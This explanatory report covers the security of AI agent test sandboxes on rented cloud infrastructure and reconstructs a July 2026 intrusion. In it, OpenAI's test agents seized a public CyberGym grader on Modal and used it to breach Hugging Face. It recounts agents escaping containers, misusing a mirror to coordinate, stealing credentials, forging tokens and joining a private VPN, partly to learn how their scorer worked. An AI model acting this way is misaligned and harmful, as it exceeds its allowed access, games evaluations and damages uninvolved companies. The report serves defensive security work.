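# Security of AI agent test environments that customers run on rented infrastructure

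## What a customer-run evaluation sandbox is and who controls it

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Researchers and companies test agents by setting them tasks and checking the results. Nobody can read an agent's commands in advance, so testers run them in an evaluation sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. Testers often rent the machines from a cloud provider, in which case neither the provider nor the company that trained the model fully controls what happens there. The security of these rented sandboxes became a public issue in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing took over an unrelated customer's sandbox and used it as a base to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

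### What an agent evaluation needs

An agent test has more parts than a chatbot test, which can consist of a question, an answer and a rule for marking it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with defined inputs and a standard for success, and a grader as the logic that scores what the agent did. It also describes two kinds of harness. An agent harness passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results, which turns the model's text into commands that a computer runs. An evaluation harness runs the whole test by giving out tasks, recording each step and adding up the grades.

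The model usually runs outside the sandbox, which runs the commands the model requests. Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is typical. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, Inspect also sits outside the sandbox and sends commands in when the model asks for them. The model may therefore run in its developer's data centre, the framework on a researcher's server and the sandbox on rented machines, with a different organisation in charge of each. AISI also rates isolation on three scales, and a sandbox can do well on one and badly on another. The scales cover which tools the model may use, how well the host machine is protected from the code, and what the code can reach over the network.

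A container packages a program with the files it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the same machine, but ordinary containers all share that machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine that contains little beyond its kernel and the program. The choice among these three affects how hard it is for code to break into other customers' work. Docker, a company best known for container software, gives each of its agent sandboxes a separate kernel that shares no memory or processes with the host.

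An endpoint is a network address where a service accepts requests. Outbound access means the connections a sandbox can open to other systems. The two are separate settings, and their defaults can differ. Sandboxes rented from Modal, a cloud company, cannot accept incoming connections by default. They can contact any public internet address until the customer restricts outbound access, according to Modal's *Networking and security*.

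### CyberGym and ExploitGym

Two tests of hacking ability come up repeatedly in the events of 2026. For the older one, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 historical vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agent receives a written description of a flaw and the program's source code from before the repair, and it has to produce an input that sets the flaw off. The grader runs this input on two compiled copies of the program, one from before the repair and one from after. The agent succeeds if the old copy crashes and the repaired one does not. Both copies contain sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds in and that halt a program when it misuses memory. Reading the answer would not settle whether it works, so the grader has to execute it. The agent can also submit again and again, and it sees the program's output each time. This makes the CyberGym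 grader a live service that stays open for the whole test, which matters a good deal for security. (The paper's best scores, around 20%, belong to models from 2025 and say little about current ones.)

In the original test, the agent mostly reads code and sends inputs elsewhere. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), puts the agent in the same environment where the program is built, since engineers use coding agents that way, and asks it to find a flaw, prove it and repair it. This makes the 920 tasks more realistic, but the researchers also had to add restrictions to keep the agent from cheating, for instance by altering the test script.

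*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops. The agent receives an input that already triggers a flaw and must build a working attack, one that runs code with privileges it should not have. There are 898 tasks: 520 on ordinary programs, 185 on the JavaScript engine inside Chrome and 193 on the Linux kernel. Each target holds a secret string, the "flag", that only a successful attack can read. A second AI agent then reviews the record to judge whether the attack used the intended flaw. The evaluator has to build and launch many versions of each program, because an attack depends on how the program lies in memory while it runs, and because the test compares the same program with various defences on and off.

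In the results from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, with two hours allowed for each task. The agents captured more flags than that, 226 and 210 respectively, because they often got in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. This was a scoring problem, and it is also a concern for anyone hosting such a test, because a capable agent will try routes that the evaluator did not plan.

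Evaluators rent machines because testing agents takes so much computing time. In the same experiments, GPT-5.5 spent about 70 minutes on the average task, which comes to over 1,000 hours of sandbox time for one pass by one model. Wang and colleagues used large rented machines on Google Cloud alongside a server of another make, and gave each agent a container with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. They routed each agent's outbound traffic through a proxy that refused any destination not on an allowlist. The list covered software packages and the tools for building the JavaScript engine.

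### Why the safeguards are off

Developers put filters around their released models to block requests for help with attacks, so a test with the filters on mostly measures the filters. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, they stopped 88.2% of ExploitGym runs before the agent used any tools, and the remaining runs did not get past initial exploration. The main experiments therefore used two access programmes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lift the filters for approved security research. Even with the filters lifted, a model may refuse tasks because of its training, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 on safety grounds.

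In its technical report on the July 2026 incident, OpenAI gives the same reason for its internal practice. It wants to know the most a model can do so that it can design safeguards to match, and a filtered run would understate that. The reasoning is sound, and I think most evaluators would agree, but it makes safety during unfiltered runs depend more on the sandbox.

A released product uses both a filter and a sandbox to protect possible victims from the model, but a cyber test relies mostly on the sandbox, even though the model has been asked to attack things.

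### Four parties and what each controls

Four roles matter in a test on rented infrastructure. The developer trained the model. The evaluator designs or runs the test. The customer rents the machines and configures what runs on them. The provider owns or operates the machines and the software that separates customers from each other.

| | Developer | Evaluator | Customer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
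| Model | Controls the model and its filters | Chooses the model; may ask for filters off | No control | No control |
| Application (harness, grader, endpoint) | No control | Designs it | Deploys it and decides who may enter | No control over its design |
| Network settings | No control | Knows what the test needs to reach | Sets them | Supplies the controls and the defaults |
| Isolation layer | No control | No control | Picks from what is on offer | Builds and repairs it |
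| Logs | Requests to the model, if it hosts the model | Record of each test run | Records of its own application | Records of the platform |

One organisation can hold several roles. The academics behind ExploitGym were both evaluator and customer, while Google both provided machines and developed one of the models tested. Writing a test does not give someone a role when other people run it. Hugging Face said of the July incident that OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure and that the test's maintainers had no part in operating that environment (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

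Logs are the most scattered item in the table. A developer can see its model's requests without seeing what the sandbox then sent over the internet. The provider may see the machine's activity but not know that an agent caused it. Logs also expire. Modal keeps a customer's container logs for one day on its cheapest plan and 30 days on the next plan up, and for some of its server products it never stores the content of requests.

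### Three arrangements

In a developer's own sandbox, one company controls nearly everything listed in the table. OpenAI gave each run its own container, with a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer, and controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came from a mirror, an internal copy of public software libraries, so that containers would not have to contact the internet directly. The rules were stricter for some workloads than for others. A company in this position can change any setting or stop the model without asking anyone, but it still depends on other companies' software. OpenAI's mirror, for example, ran on Artifactory, a JFrog product.

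An outside testing organisation controls the tasks, the harness and the sandbox, while the developer keeps the model and can withdraw access to it. These organisations increasingly share tools. AISI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect and now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect, partly for the secure sandboxes. Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a version of the test for Inspect, is an example of a closed set-up. It uses four containers: one for the agent, one for the flawed program, one for the repaired program, and one that carries submissions between the others. The agent has no internet access and cannot contact the two programs directly. The set-up requires 236 GB of storage.

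A benchmark group can spare others the work of running the grader by hosting it as a public service on rented machines. Outside teams run their agents on their own systems and submit only the answers, which are all marked by the same grader. The group then runs strangers' code on machines rented in its own name. The service that OpenAI's agents took over in July was of this type. OpenAI identifies it as a CyberGym application, and neither OpenAI nor Modal, the provider, has named the customer. Modal says the customer left the endpoint open to the public without authentication and designed the application to compile and run code from anyone on the internet. The application was therefore meant to run unknown code. The security problems were the lack of authentication and the ability of code inside the application to contact outside systems.

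### Shared responsibility and its gap

Cloud companies divide security duties under a model they call shared responsibility. Vercel, a web-hosting company, describes the usual division, in which the provider is responsible for computing, storage and networking, and the customer for its data, applications and user access. Providers have begun to write versions for agents. Alibaba Cloud tells customers of its agent sandbox that isolation does not make all code safe to run, and that they must configure and authorise what runs inside. Under Modal's more specific version, Modal patches the platform and supplies the means of isolation, while the customer decides which endpoints to expose and how to authenticate visitors, limits the outbound access of untrusted code, keeps credentials away from that code and monitors its own application.

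On paper, somebody did have the duty that went unperformed in July, but Modal's division of responsibilities gives nobody the job of checking that a customer has done its part. Even if the provider does its part perfectly, a customer's sandbox can still cause harm. Cloudflare, another provider, warns customers that isolation does not limit what code does inside its own sandbox, and that they should assume the code will use every credential and connection it can reach.

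Developers, like providers, leave responsibility for the sandbox to the customer. Anthropic lets customers run its agents in sandboxes that they host themselves, and its *Security model* makes those customers responsible for the sandbox's contents, outbound access and logs. Anthropic does not inspect the sandbox, and its own security boundary "stops at the sandbox". In research, the customer may be a few academics working to a deadline.

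The rule for dividing work between provider and customer is easiest to defend where a careless customer mainly loses its own data. Many customers pay for a provider that does not read their code or traffic, and an open endpoint looks the same from outside whether its owner meant to open it or forgot to close it. But a badly configured agent test can harm a company that has no contract with anyone involved, and the rule does not account for that company.

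### An invented example

In this fictional case, a university group writes a code-security test of 500 tasks. Each task has an old version of an open-source program with a known flaw, the repaired version, and a reference solution that the group keeps private. The group rents sandboxes from a cloud provider and runs agents in them. The agents use a model from a developer's paid service, with the cyber filters off under an access programme. The group also uses the sandboxes to grade code from a dozen outside teams, which run agents on their own machines and send the code to the group's endpoint. A sandbox there compiles the code, runs it against both versions of the program and returns a result.

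The sandboxes need software packages to build the programs. The group's account holds a key for the developer's service and a token for the site that stores the dataset. One doctoral student maintains all of this, and nobody watches it at weekends.

The group is both evaluator and customer for its own runs. When an outside team submits code, that team is the evaluator, and the developer of its model may never have heard of the group. The provider knows only the group and its payment details. The student made the endpoint public to get the grader working and left outbound access on the provider's default, which allows connections to any internet address.

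## The July 2026 intrusion that ran from a public test environment

The CyberGym application on Modal had a real open endpoint like the one in that example. Agents that OpenAI was testing found it on 9 July and used it as a base until 13 July, mostly to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face, the victim, published its fullest account of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its staff reconstructed the events from logs that the agents had left on the rented sandbox and compared those logs with the company's own records. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Both companies give times in UTC.

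### From OpenAI's test to a rented container

OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, just after rebuilding a package mirror that agents had taken over in an earlier run. It then launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, intending each to work alone. The agents in the attack that followed ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never planned to release. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that the internal model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. They work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and they spent six days at OpenAI reviewing transcripts and messages.

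Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in the company's own tests. Of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, 93% came from that group.

At 00:06 on 8 July an agent reached a public web page through the rebuilt package mirror. Later that day agents began using the mirror to leave each other messages. OpenAI had intended neither use. By Wijk and colleagues' count, about 1,200 agents ended up on this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board let an agent share anything useful it found with hundreds of others, so an open endpoint that might otherwise have helped one agent could help many.

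At 03:32 on 9 July an agent posted an access key for the CyberGym application on Modal, with instructions for exploiting it. OpenAI's table of events puts the first code execution there at 08:30. By 11:34 agents had root (full administrator rights) inside the customer's container, but they could still run only one command per submission to the grader. By 20:16, less than twelve hours after the first code execution, two agents had an interactive session, in which they could enter one command after another and read the results. They could then use the grader as a general-purpose computer with an internet connection.

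Hugging Face dates these steps earlier, with the first recovered action at 02:28 and the first root command at 04:01 (Dubach, 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). The earlier times fit better with the instructions posted at 03:32, since an agent would have had trouble writing them before any agent had got in. The two companies also used different records. Hugging Face had logs from the container itself, while the transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues had no times for individual actions.

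### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset that caused Hugging Face's processing servers to disclose confidential data, including credentials for the company's production systems. That afternoon agents began running their own commands on those servers.

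The agents went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets. Hugging Face found no alterations in the software it had shipped, although Dubach points out that the agents had write permissions, so the damage could have been worse. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and the last action it recovered is from 14:14 that day.

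Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an autonomous agent system and said the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

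Accounts of what the agents were after differ somewhat. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that the models wanted solutions to ExploitGym, and Hugging Face also thought they were trying to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues, who read the agents' reasoning, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to compute the secret flags, but they believed a second check of their transcripts would disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for other people's test runs as clues. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone who hosts a grader, because it would make the grading software a target even where the answers are stored elsewhere.

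### What the agents used the container for

Hugging Face called the rented sandbox, a container on Modal, a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign". A staging point is a system an intruder uses to store tools and data, send instructions or relay traffic to another target. The agents had other staging points, including an account on an artifact-storage service that OpenAI does not name, but the Modal container could also run programs.

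They did run programs in the container, such as a scan of Hugging Face datasets that they launched on the morning of 12 July. They also used it as an outbound relay. According to OpenAI, the relay uses included sending queries to other companies' services with credentials that had leaked earlier, forwarding requests through short-lived tunnels, returning results through public text-sharing sites, publishing results in public Hugging Face repositories, and sharing data with other agent runs.

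Requests from OpenAI's own sandboxes could reach the outside only through the package mirror, used in a way its designers had not planned, but the container on Modal had an ordinary internet connection. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents built and maintained shared tools for reaching the internet through the container, so agents that had never broken into anything themselves could use it too.

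On 12 July an agent working inside the container downloaded a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's Hugging Face account. It used a forged access token, which passed as genuine because the agents had taken the material Hugging Face uses to sign such tokens. A few hours later, at 17:28, an agent brought the same file into OpenAI's environment through the mirror.

The last use of the container in OpenAI's account was to join Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face restricted access to its code repositories partly by network, so a valid credential was not enough for a request from outside. Staff connect to the internal network through a VPN, a service that lets a remote machine join it over an encrypted link. The agents had taken a VPN key from Hugging Face's systems on the evening of 11 July. At 22:59 on 12 July they installed the VPN software on the container and enrolled it, which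 connected a third party's test environment on Modal to the private network. By 00:50 the next day they were downloading source code through that connection.

Hugging Face also states that the sandbox had no direct network path to its production servers, which seems at odds with this. But the agents did not need one for most of the campaign. They left instructions and collected results in public datasets on Hugging Face, which they read from the container. The VPN was in place only in roughly the last fifteen hours, and OpenAI reports that the agents used it to access code.

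### What 17,600 actions measure

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the campaign, gives a total of 17,613 recovered actions, which Hugging Face sorted into about 6,280 clusters. The actions span four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day: 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. The agents did not get into Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. About 28% of the recovered actions therefore come from before that, when the work consisted of getting control of the container, setting up there and looking around. A provider or customer watching the container would have had two days of activity to notice before the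 victim had anything to detect.

The total is a minimum because it covers only what Hugging Face could recover from the sandbox and match with its own logs. It leaves out much of what happened inside OpenAI, where agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. The total also includes unsuccessful steps. In the original text of the timeline, Hugging Face says that most actions led nowhere and that the sheer number of attempts eventually produced a way through.

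### How the descriptions of the environment changed

Modal's name became public on 28 July, when its chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, spoke to Reuters and other outlets. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* carried his statement the same day. The following descriptions of the environment were public by the end of August.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Description of the environment |
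|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Many short-lived sandboxes; no provider named |
| 27 July | Hugging Face, first version of the timeline | An external sandbox on a third-party provider's infrastructure |
| 28 July | OpenAI | One of four accounts on outside services, used as a relay and staging path; service not named |
| 28 July | Modal's Bubna, in Axios | A customer's unauthenticated endpoint; platform not compromised |
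| 30 July | Hugging Face, revised timeline | A test harness hosted by a user of a third-party provider |
| 26 August | OpenAI | A publicly accessible CyberGym application hosted on Modal |

(OpenAI's entry for 28 July does not name Modal. Quartz (2026) passes on a Reuters report in which an unnamed person identified Modal as one of the four services, and the description of the relay matches the one in OpenAI's August report.)

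Hugging Face reworded its description of who ran the environment. The first version read "public code-evaluation external sandbox hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", and it still appears in extracts that skybrian posted on the forum Tildes, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. By 3 August, when Schneier quoted the passage, the wording was "harness hosted by a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". Dubach traces the change to an edit of 30 July.

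The first wording was not false, but it omitted the customer, so a reader could easily think the sandbox was the provider's own. The Tildes poster wrote that the third-party provider "was an unsecured sandbox on Modal", confusing the company with something one of its customers had built. The revised sentence attributes the sandbox to a user. In the same edit, Hugging Face stopped calling the contents of the five datasets challenge solutions and wrote instead that names and files suggested a connection to the two benchmarks.

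The correction also mattered to the Berkeley researchers behind CyberGym, because many readers must have concluded that they had left their own server open. On 29 July Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the agents had reached infrastructure tied to CyberGym, which it described as the project behind ExploitGym. Modal declined to comment on that link. In a Bloomberg report that Claims Journal republished, Jingxuan He, one of the researchers, said that several versions of CyberGym are in use and that he did not know who was responsible for this one. He added that whoever set it up had not done so securely.

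According to Dubach, Hugging Face's correction attributes the harness to an unknown third party, who had labelled it CyberGym. The harness also had an endpoint that the original CyberGym software does not provide. The name therefore shows where the idea for the application and probably much of its code came from, but not who ran it. If the agents came in through the added endpoint, the weakness was not in the published benchmark.

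The sources also disagree on whether the application required authentication. Modal describes an endpoint without authentication, and the main text of OpenAI's report agrees. Yet OpenAI's table of events mentions a CyberGym API key, a secret string that a program presents to gain access. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in early August, and the summary describes the application as having "a weak API key". OpenAI's July update is also consistent with a key, because it described the models as using publicly exposed credentials on all four accounts.

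The application may have asked for a key in some places but not in the one that ran code, or the key may have been so easy to get that Modal and OpenAI did not count it as authentication. The public record does not settle this. If the agents found or guessed a key, other evaluators would be wrong to conclude from the phrase "no authentication" that adding one would have kept the agents out.

### A breached application on an intact platform

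Some of the press reported that a second company had been hacked. Axios did so in the text of its 28 July story, although the headline mentions only a second account. Fortune's *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* (Nolan, 2026) correctly places the breach at a customer of a second company in its headline, but its opening sentence says the agents breached the second company itself, which the next paragraph names as Modal. Bloomberg reported more precisely that the models gained access to a customer account on Modal. Modal says that nobody compromised its platform or its isolation "in any way" and that the intrusion affected no other customer's work.

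Modal's position and the fact of a breach are compatible because they concern different layers. An intruder who takes over a customer's application gets the files, keys and connections that the application had. To compromise the platform, the intruder would also have to get out of the container and into the machine underneath, another customer's container or the systems Modal uses to manage them all. Root access inside a container gives the intruder administrative control only over that customer's rented space.

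The invented university group could end up in the same position. An intruder who took over its grading container and found the group's keys there could spend the group's credit with the model developer, copy the private reference solutions and attack a stranger's server, all without affecting the provider's other customers. The provider could then inspect its machines, find nothing wrong and truthfully report that its platform was intact.

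It is less clear to what extent the agents had to break into the application. Modal describes it as built to compile and run code from anyone, which would make the agents' first commands close to normal use. But Bubna also told Axios that the customer's code "had a vulnerability that was exploited", and OpenAI writes that its model exploited the application. Both accounts can be right, because a grader that is supposed to run a submitted program once and return a result should not give the sender a lasting session with administrator rights. The agents took most of a day to get from running their first commands to having such a session.

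Much of the evidence that Modal's platform was not compromised comes from Modal, which has an obvious interest in the answer. OpenAI agrees in its report, but quotes Modal on the point. OpenAI also has separate grounds for agreeing, since it holds its agents' transcripts, and in July it reported a platform-level compromise at Hugging Face and nothing comparable elsewhere. Wijk and colleagues refer to a "customer-deployed" sandbox, which is consistent with Modal's claim, but their work did not test that claim because the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded the extent of the compromise.

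However, the same family of agents could get out of containers. On 9 July one of them gained root access on the virtual machine that held its sandbox at OpenAI, and on 19 July agents there escaped from another container through a known flaw in the operating system's kernel. Modal did not say in its statement whether they tried anything similar on its machines. Modal's claim is still the best reading of the evidence, and nothing in the other companies' accounts contradicts it. Other providers would learn more if Modal explained whether its isolation withstood an attack or was never attacked.

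The intact isolation did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents attacked the company over ordinary internet connections, which the container could open.

### What is still not public

The unnamed customer whose application the agents took over could be a company, a university group or an individual, so the phrase "second company" may be wrong. It is also unclear whether the customer was marking other people's submissions or had put up a private copy for its own use and forgotten about it. OpenAI said in July that it was notifying the owners of affected services, but that does not establish when or how the customer found out.

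Modal has not published what its monitoring recorded, when it first learned of the problem or when the endpoint closed. During the campaign, the container ran commands as root, fetched a 731 MB file and joined another company's VPN. Any of these might have shown up in a provider's records, but a provider that avoids looking at its customers' code and traffic could have missed them all. Some of the evidence may be gone, since OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only a week after the last recovered action. If the customer was on Modal's cheapest plan, which keeps logs for one day, the logs that Hugging Face retrieved from the sandbox during its response may be the main surviving record of what the agents did there.

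It is also unknown how long the endpoint had been open and whether anyone else had used it before the agents did. A long exposure would suggest that customers and providers rarely check for open endpoints. Even a short one would be little comfort, because by Hugging Face's times the agents were active on the sandbox about 26 hours after the first of them reached the internet.

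## Controlling who can use the environment and what credentials it holds

Anyone who hosts an agent test environment should first decide who may send code to it and which credentials that code could access. A customer can make both decisions without the provider's help, and they cost less than most other defences.

### Why an open grader is riskier than an open website

A grader that compiles and runs submissions lets every visitor run their own code, even when it works as designed. Each visitor gets a processor, some storage and whatever connections the sandbox can open. On an ordinary public website, visitors only send data, such as a search term, and an attacker has to find a flaw in the owner's programs to make the server do anything else. On a grader, flaws matter when a visitor tries to go further, such as by turning a single run into a lasting session, as the agents did on Modal in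 July.

Intruders are also harder to spot on a grader because it runs strangers' code all day. Its owner can't assume, as a website's owner can, that a stranger who runs commands has broken in. In a hacking test, even legitimate submissions attack a target.

Benchmark authors open their graders to others because a public leaderboard needs scores that can be compared and reproduced, and because a shared grader is convenient. Wang and colleagues expect each evaluator to run their own CyberGym submission server, but the full server data takes up about 10 TB, so a team that needs all of it has an obvious reason to use someone else's server. A reduced version with only the compiled programs takes up about 130 GB.

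CyberGym's published instructions suit a private network better than the open internet. The example command makes the server accept connections on every network address the machine has, which is convenient when the agents run in neighbouring containers but unsafe when one of the addresses is public. The instructions set an access key before the command that checks stored results, but not before the command that submits an answer, and the key is a sample that anyone can read. A server with these settings would be consistent with both Modal's mention of an unauthenticated endpoint and OpenAI's mention of a CyberGym API key. The July customer may have used different settings, since it had changed the software and nobody has published its configuration.

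### From no endpoint to automatic shutdown

The safest grader has no public endpoint. Outside teams either run their own copy or give their agents to the evaluator to run. Strangers then cannot reach the grader, so they cannot exploit an unknown flaw in its login. If teams run their own copies, each one needs the storage, and the test material cannot stay private. If the evaluator runs the agents, it pays for everyone's computing.

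A private network still needs authentication inside it. Ray, an open-source system that spreads computing jobs over many machines, is also designed to run submitted code. Anyscale's advice on a flaw in Ray, *Ray CVE-2025-62593 KEV*, points out that every machine inside the network boundary can in effect submit work. It calls isolation and authentication "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other", and recommends turning on authentication in development too, because attackers could exploit the flaw there.

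If outsiders need to submit work, the host can give each team its own account. The host then knows who sent what and can block one team without affecting the rest. Research contests already work this way. According to the AICA Challenge's *Challenge submission* page, registered entrants receive a key for submitting their results. The Air Hockey Challenge, an older robotics contest, issued keys only after validating a team's details, according to its *Solution Submission* page. Individual accounts add administrative work, since somebody has to read the registrations and answer emails about lost keys.

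Accounts have a particular weakness in agent tests because the agent often submits its own answers, so it may hold the team's key and could leak it. In July, an agent posted a CyberGym key where hundreds of others could read it. A leaked key can do less harm if it expires soon. Daytona, a sandbox provider, offers short-lived tokens as well as standard ones. According to Daytona's *Preview*, the token in a signed link lasts 60 seconds by default and 24 hours at most, works for one port and can be revoked. A standard token covers the whole sandbox, and the customer cannot revoke it while the sandbox runs. Modal lets a customer put a label, such as a team's name, in a token, and the application receives that label in a form the visitor cannot forge. The host has to write software to issue these tokens, and a long test may fail if its token expires before the test ends.

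A visitor allowlist admits connections only from listed network addresses, so a stolen key is useless from anywhere else. This suits a partner university with fixed addresses much better than teams on rented machines, whose addresses change. A list broad enough to cover those teams would also admit the cloud provider's other customers. The list may also not apply to every type of connection. For example, Modal does not enforce its list on unencrypted tunnels, which accept visitors from any address.

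With a submission queue, a person or program checks each entry before it runs. A queue also delays feedback. The July agents needed almost nine hours of one-command submissions to get an interactive session, and a queue that ran once a day would have stretched those attempts over weeks or months. But a reviewer will struggle to spot a malicious entry when every entry is supposed to crash a program, and a queue would rule out the repeated attempts that CyberGym allows. Queues suit final leaderboard entries better than tests in progress.

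Spending and time limits reduce what a visitor can do after getting in. A host can cap the running time of each submission, the number of submissions per team and the monthly bill. In Wang and colleagues' example, the target program processes a submitted input in 3 milliseconds, so a cap of a few minutes would leave most honest entries plenty of time. A time cap ends an intruder's session only if the host then destroys the whole sandbox, including anything still running in the background. If the host caps the total bill, one team's heavy use can reach the limit and close the grader for everyone.

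Containers can shut down automatically when they are idle or after a fixed lifetime. Cloudflare shuts down idle containers unless the customer turns on a setting that pings them every 30 seconds. Idle shutdown stops forgotten graders, but an intruder's own activity may keep a container running. A fixed lifetime would remove the intruder as well. Daytona's *Sandbox* reference lists settings for both, including a set time at which the sandbox is destroyed. The July agents used their container for four days, so even replacing it daily would have forced them to break in again several times. The host has to copy out results and logs before the sandbox is destroyed, or that evidence will be lost.

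### What providers leave open

After the July intrusion, Modal advised customers to require authentication on anything they expose to the internet, allowlist addresses, limit outbound access to what the application needs, and treat all submitted code as untrusted. It added that customers can open Sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic but that "this is never the default".

Modal's documentation supports this for Sandboxes, the product the sentence names. But Modal also sells Web Functions, which give a customer's code a web address. According to Modal's *Proxy Tokens*, these are public until the customer turns on authentication. A customer could put a public Web Function in front of a closed Sandbox and have it pass every submission through, without changing any access defaults. Modal's technology chief described to Axios an endpoint that let anyone use the customer's sandboxes, which would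 fit this design. Modal has not said which product the customer used.

Managers of a Modal workspace can now block unauthenticated addresses, so any attempt to deploy one fails. An earlier version of Modal's documentation, *Proxy Auth Tokens*, describes the same public default for Web Functions but does not mention this control. It is unclear whether Modal added the control before or after July.

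According to E2B's *Restrict public access*, anyone who knows a sandbox's address can reach it by default, which is nearly the opposite of a Modal Sandbox's default. Cloudflare's *Preview URLs* describes public addresses that contain a random token. In both cases the address serves as a password, but people paste addresses into chats, logs and papers. Tensorlake requires authentication by default, but its command for exposing a port also turns off authentication for that port.

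| Service | Default | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Modal Sandbox | No incoming connections | The customer opens a port or issues a token |
| Modal Endpoint or Server | Authentication required | The customer marks it as unauthenticated |
| Modal Web Function | Public | The customer turns authentication on |
| E2B sandbox | Open to anyone with the address | The customer requires a token |
| Daytona sandbox | Authentication required | The customer sets the sandbox to public |
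| Tensorlake sandbox | Authentication required | The command that exposes a port makes it public |
| Cloudflare sandbox | No public address until the customer exposes a port | Exposing a port creates a public address with a random token |

A customer who switches a sandbox from public to private should check from an outside machine that it is no longer open to the public. OSV's *CVE-2026-54321* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in Daytona's software that left sandboxes open for up to an hour after the switch because the software kept using a stored copy of the old setting. Daytona fixed this in version 0.184.0.

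### How many AI services are exposed

Nobody seems to have counted exposed evaluation graders, but Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines, has counted related services. It found more than 294,000 distinct addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025, according to eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*. Exposure of Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, grew by 169%. Langflow has had 18 published vulnerabilities since 2024, and several flaws let a stranger run code on it without logging in.

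For *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for Ollama, a program that people use to run AI models on their own machines. They found 175,000 exposed servers, 48% of which supported tool calling, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. The security firm Intruder found over 90 exposed chatbot systems in government, marketing, finance and other sectors, including one with tools for writing files and running code.

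These figures don't show what share of graders are insecure. An address in the Censys count may require a password, and a model that supports tool calling can run code only if someone has connected it to a tool that runs code. The scans could also miss a grader like the one in July, because a provider can put many customers behind the same network addresses and tell them apart by name.

Some evidence suggests that strangers look for such services. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center searched the logs of a honeypot, a decoy machine that records attacks, and found 52 requests between 10 March and 13 April 2026 that mentioned names such as Claude, OpenAI and Hugging Face. That is a small number from one honeypot, but a host should not count on an unadvertised endpoint staying unnoticed.

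### Credentials that leak and credentials that many runs share

Authentication offers little protection if the credentials are public. The 14 Hugging Face credentials that an agent found in a public dataset gave write access to the platform, and OpenAI reports other such finds. In an unrelated run in May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, and on 9 July they found a login for an artifact-storage service in an archive of a public text-sharing site. The owners had left all of these credentials active. Searching public files for credentials is tedious for a person, but tedium doesn't limit agents, and thousands of them can search. After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

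Many research workloads inside OpenAI's own network shared one credential for the Artifactory package mirror by design. In May, agents used this credential to leave each other messages without exploiting a flaw. In June, they combined it with a flaw in Artifactory to gain administrator access. A shared credential makes it harder to tell from the logs which run did something, and its owner cannot revoke it for one run without cutting off the others.

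OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, but the agents soon found other ways through the rebuilt service. On 9 July the service issued them anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

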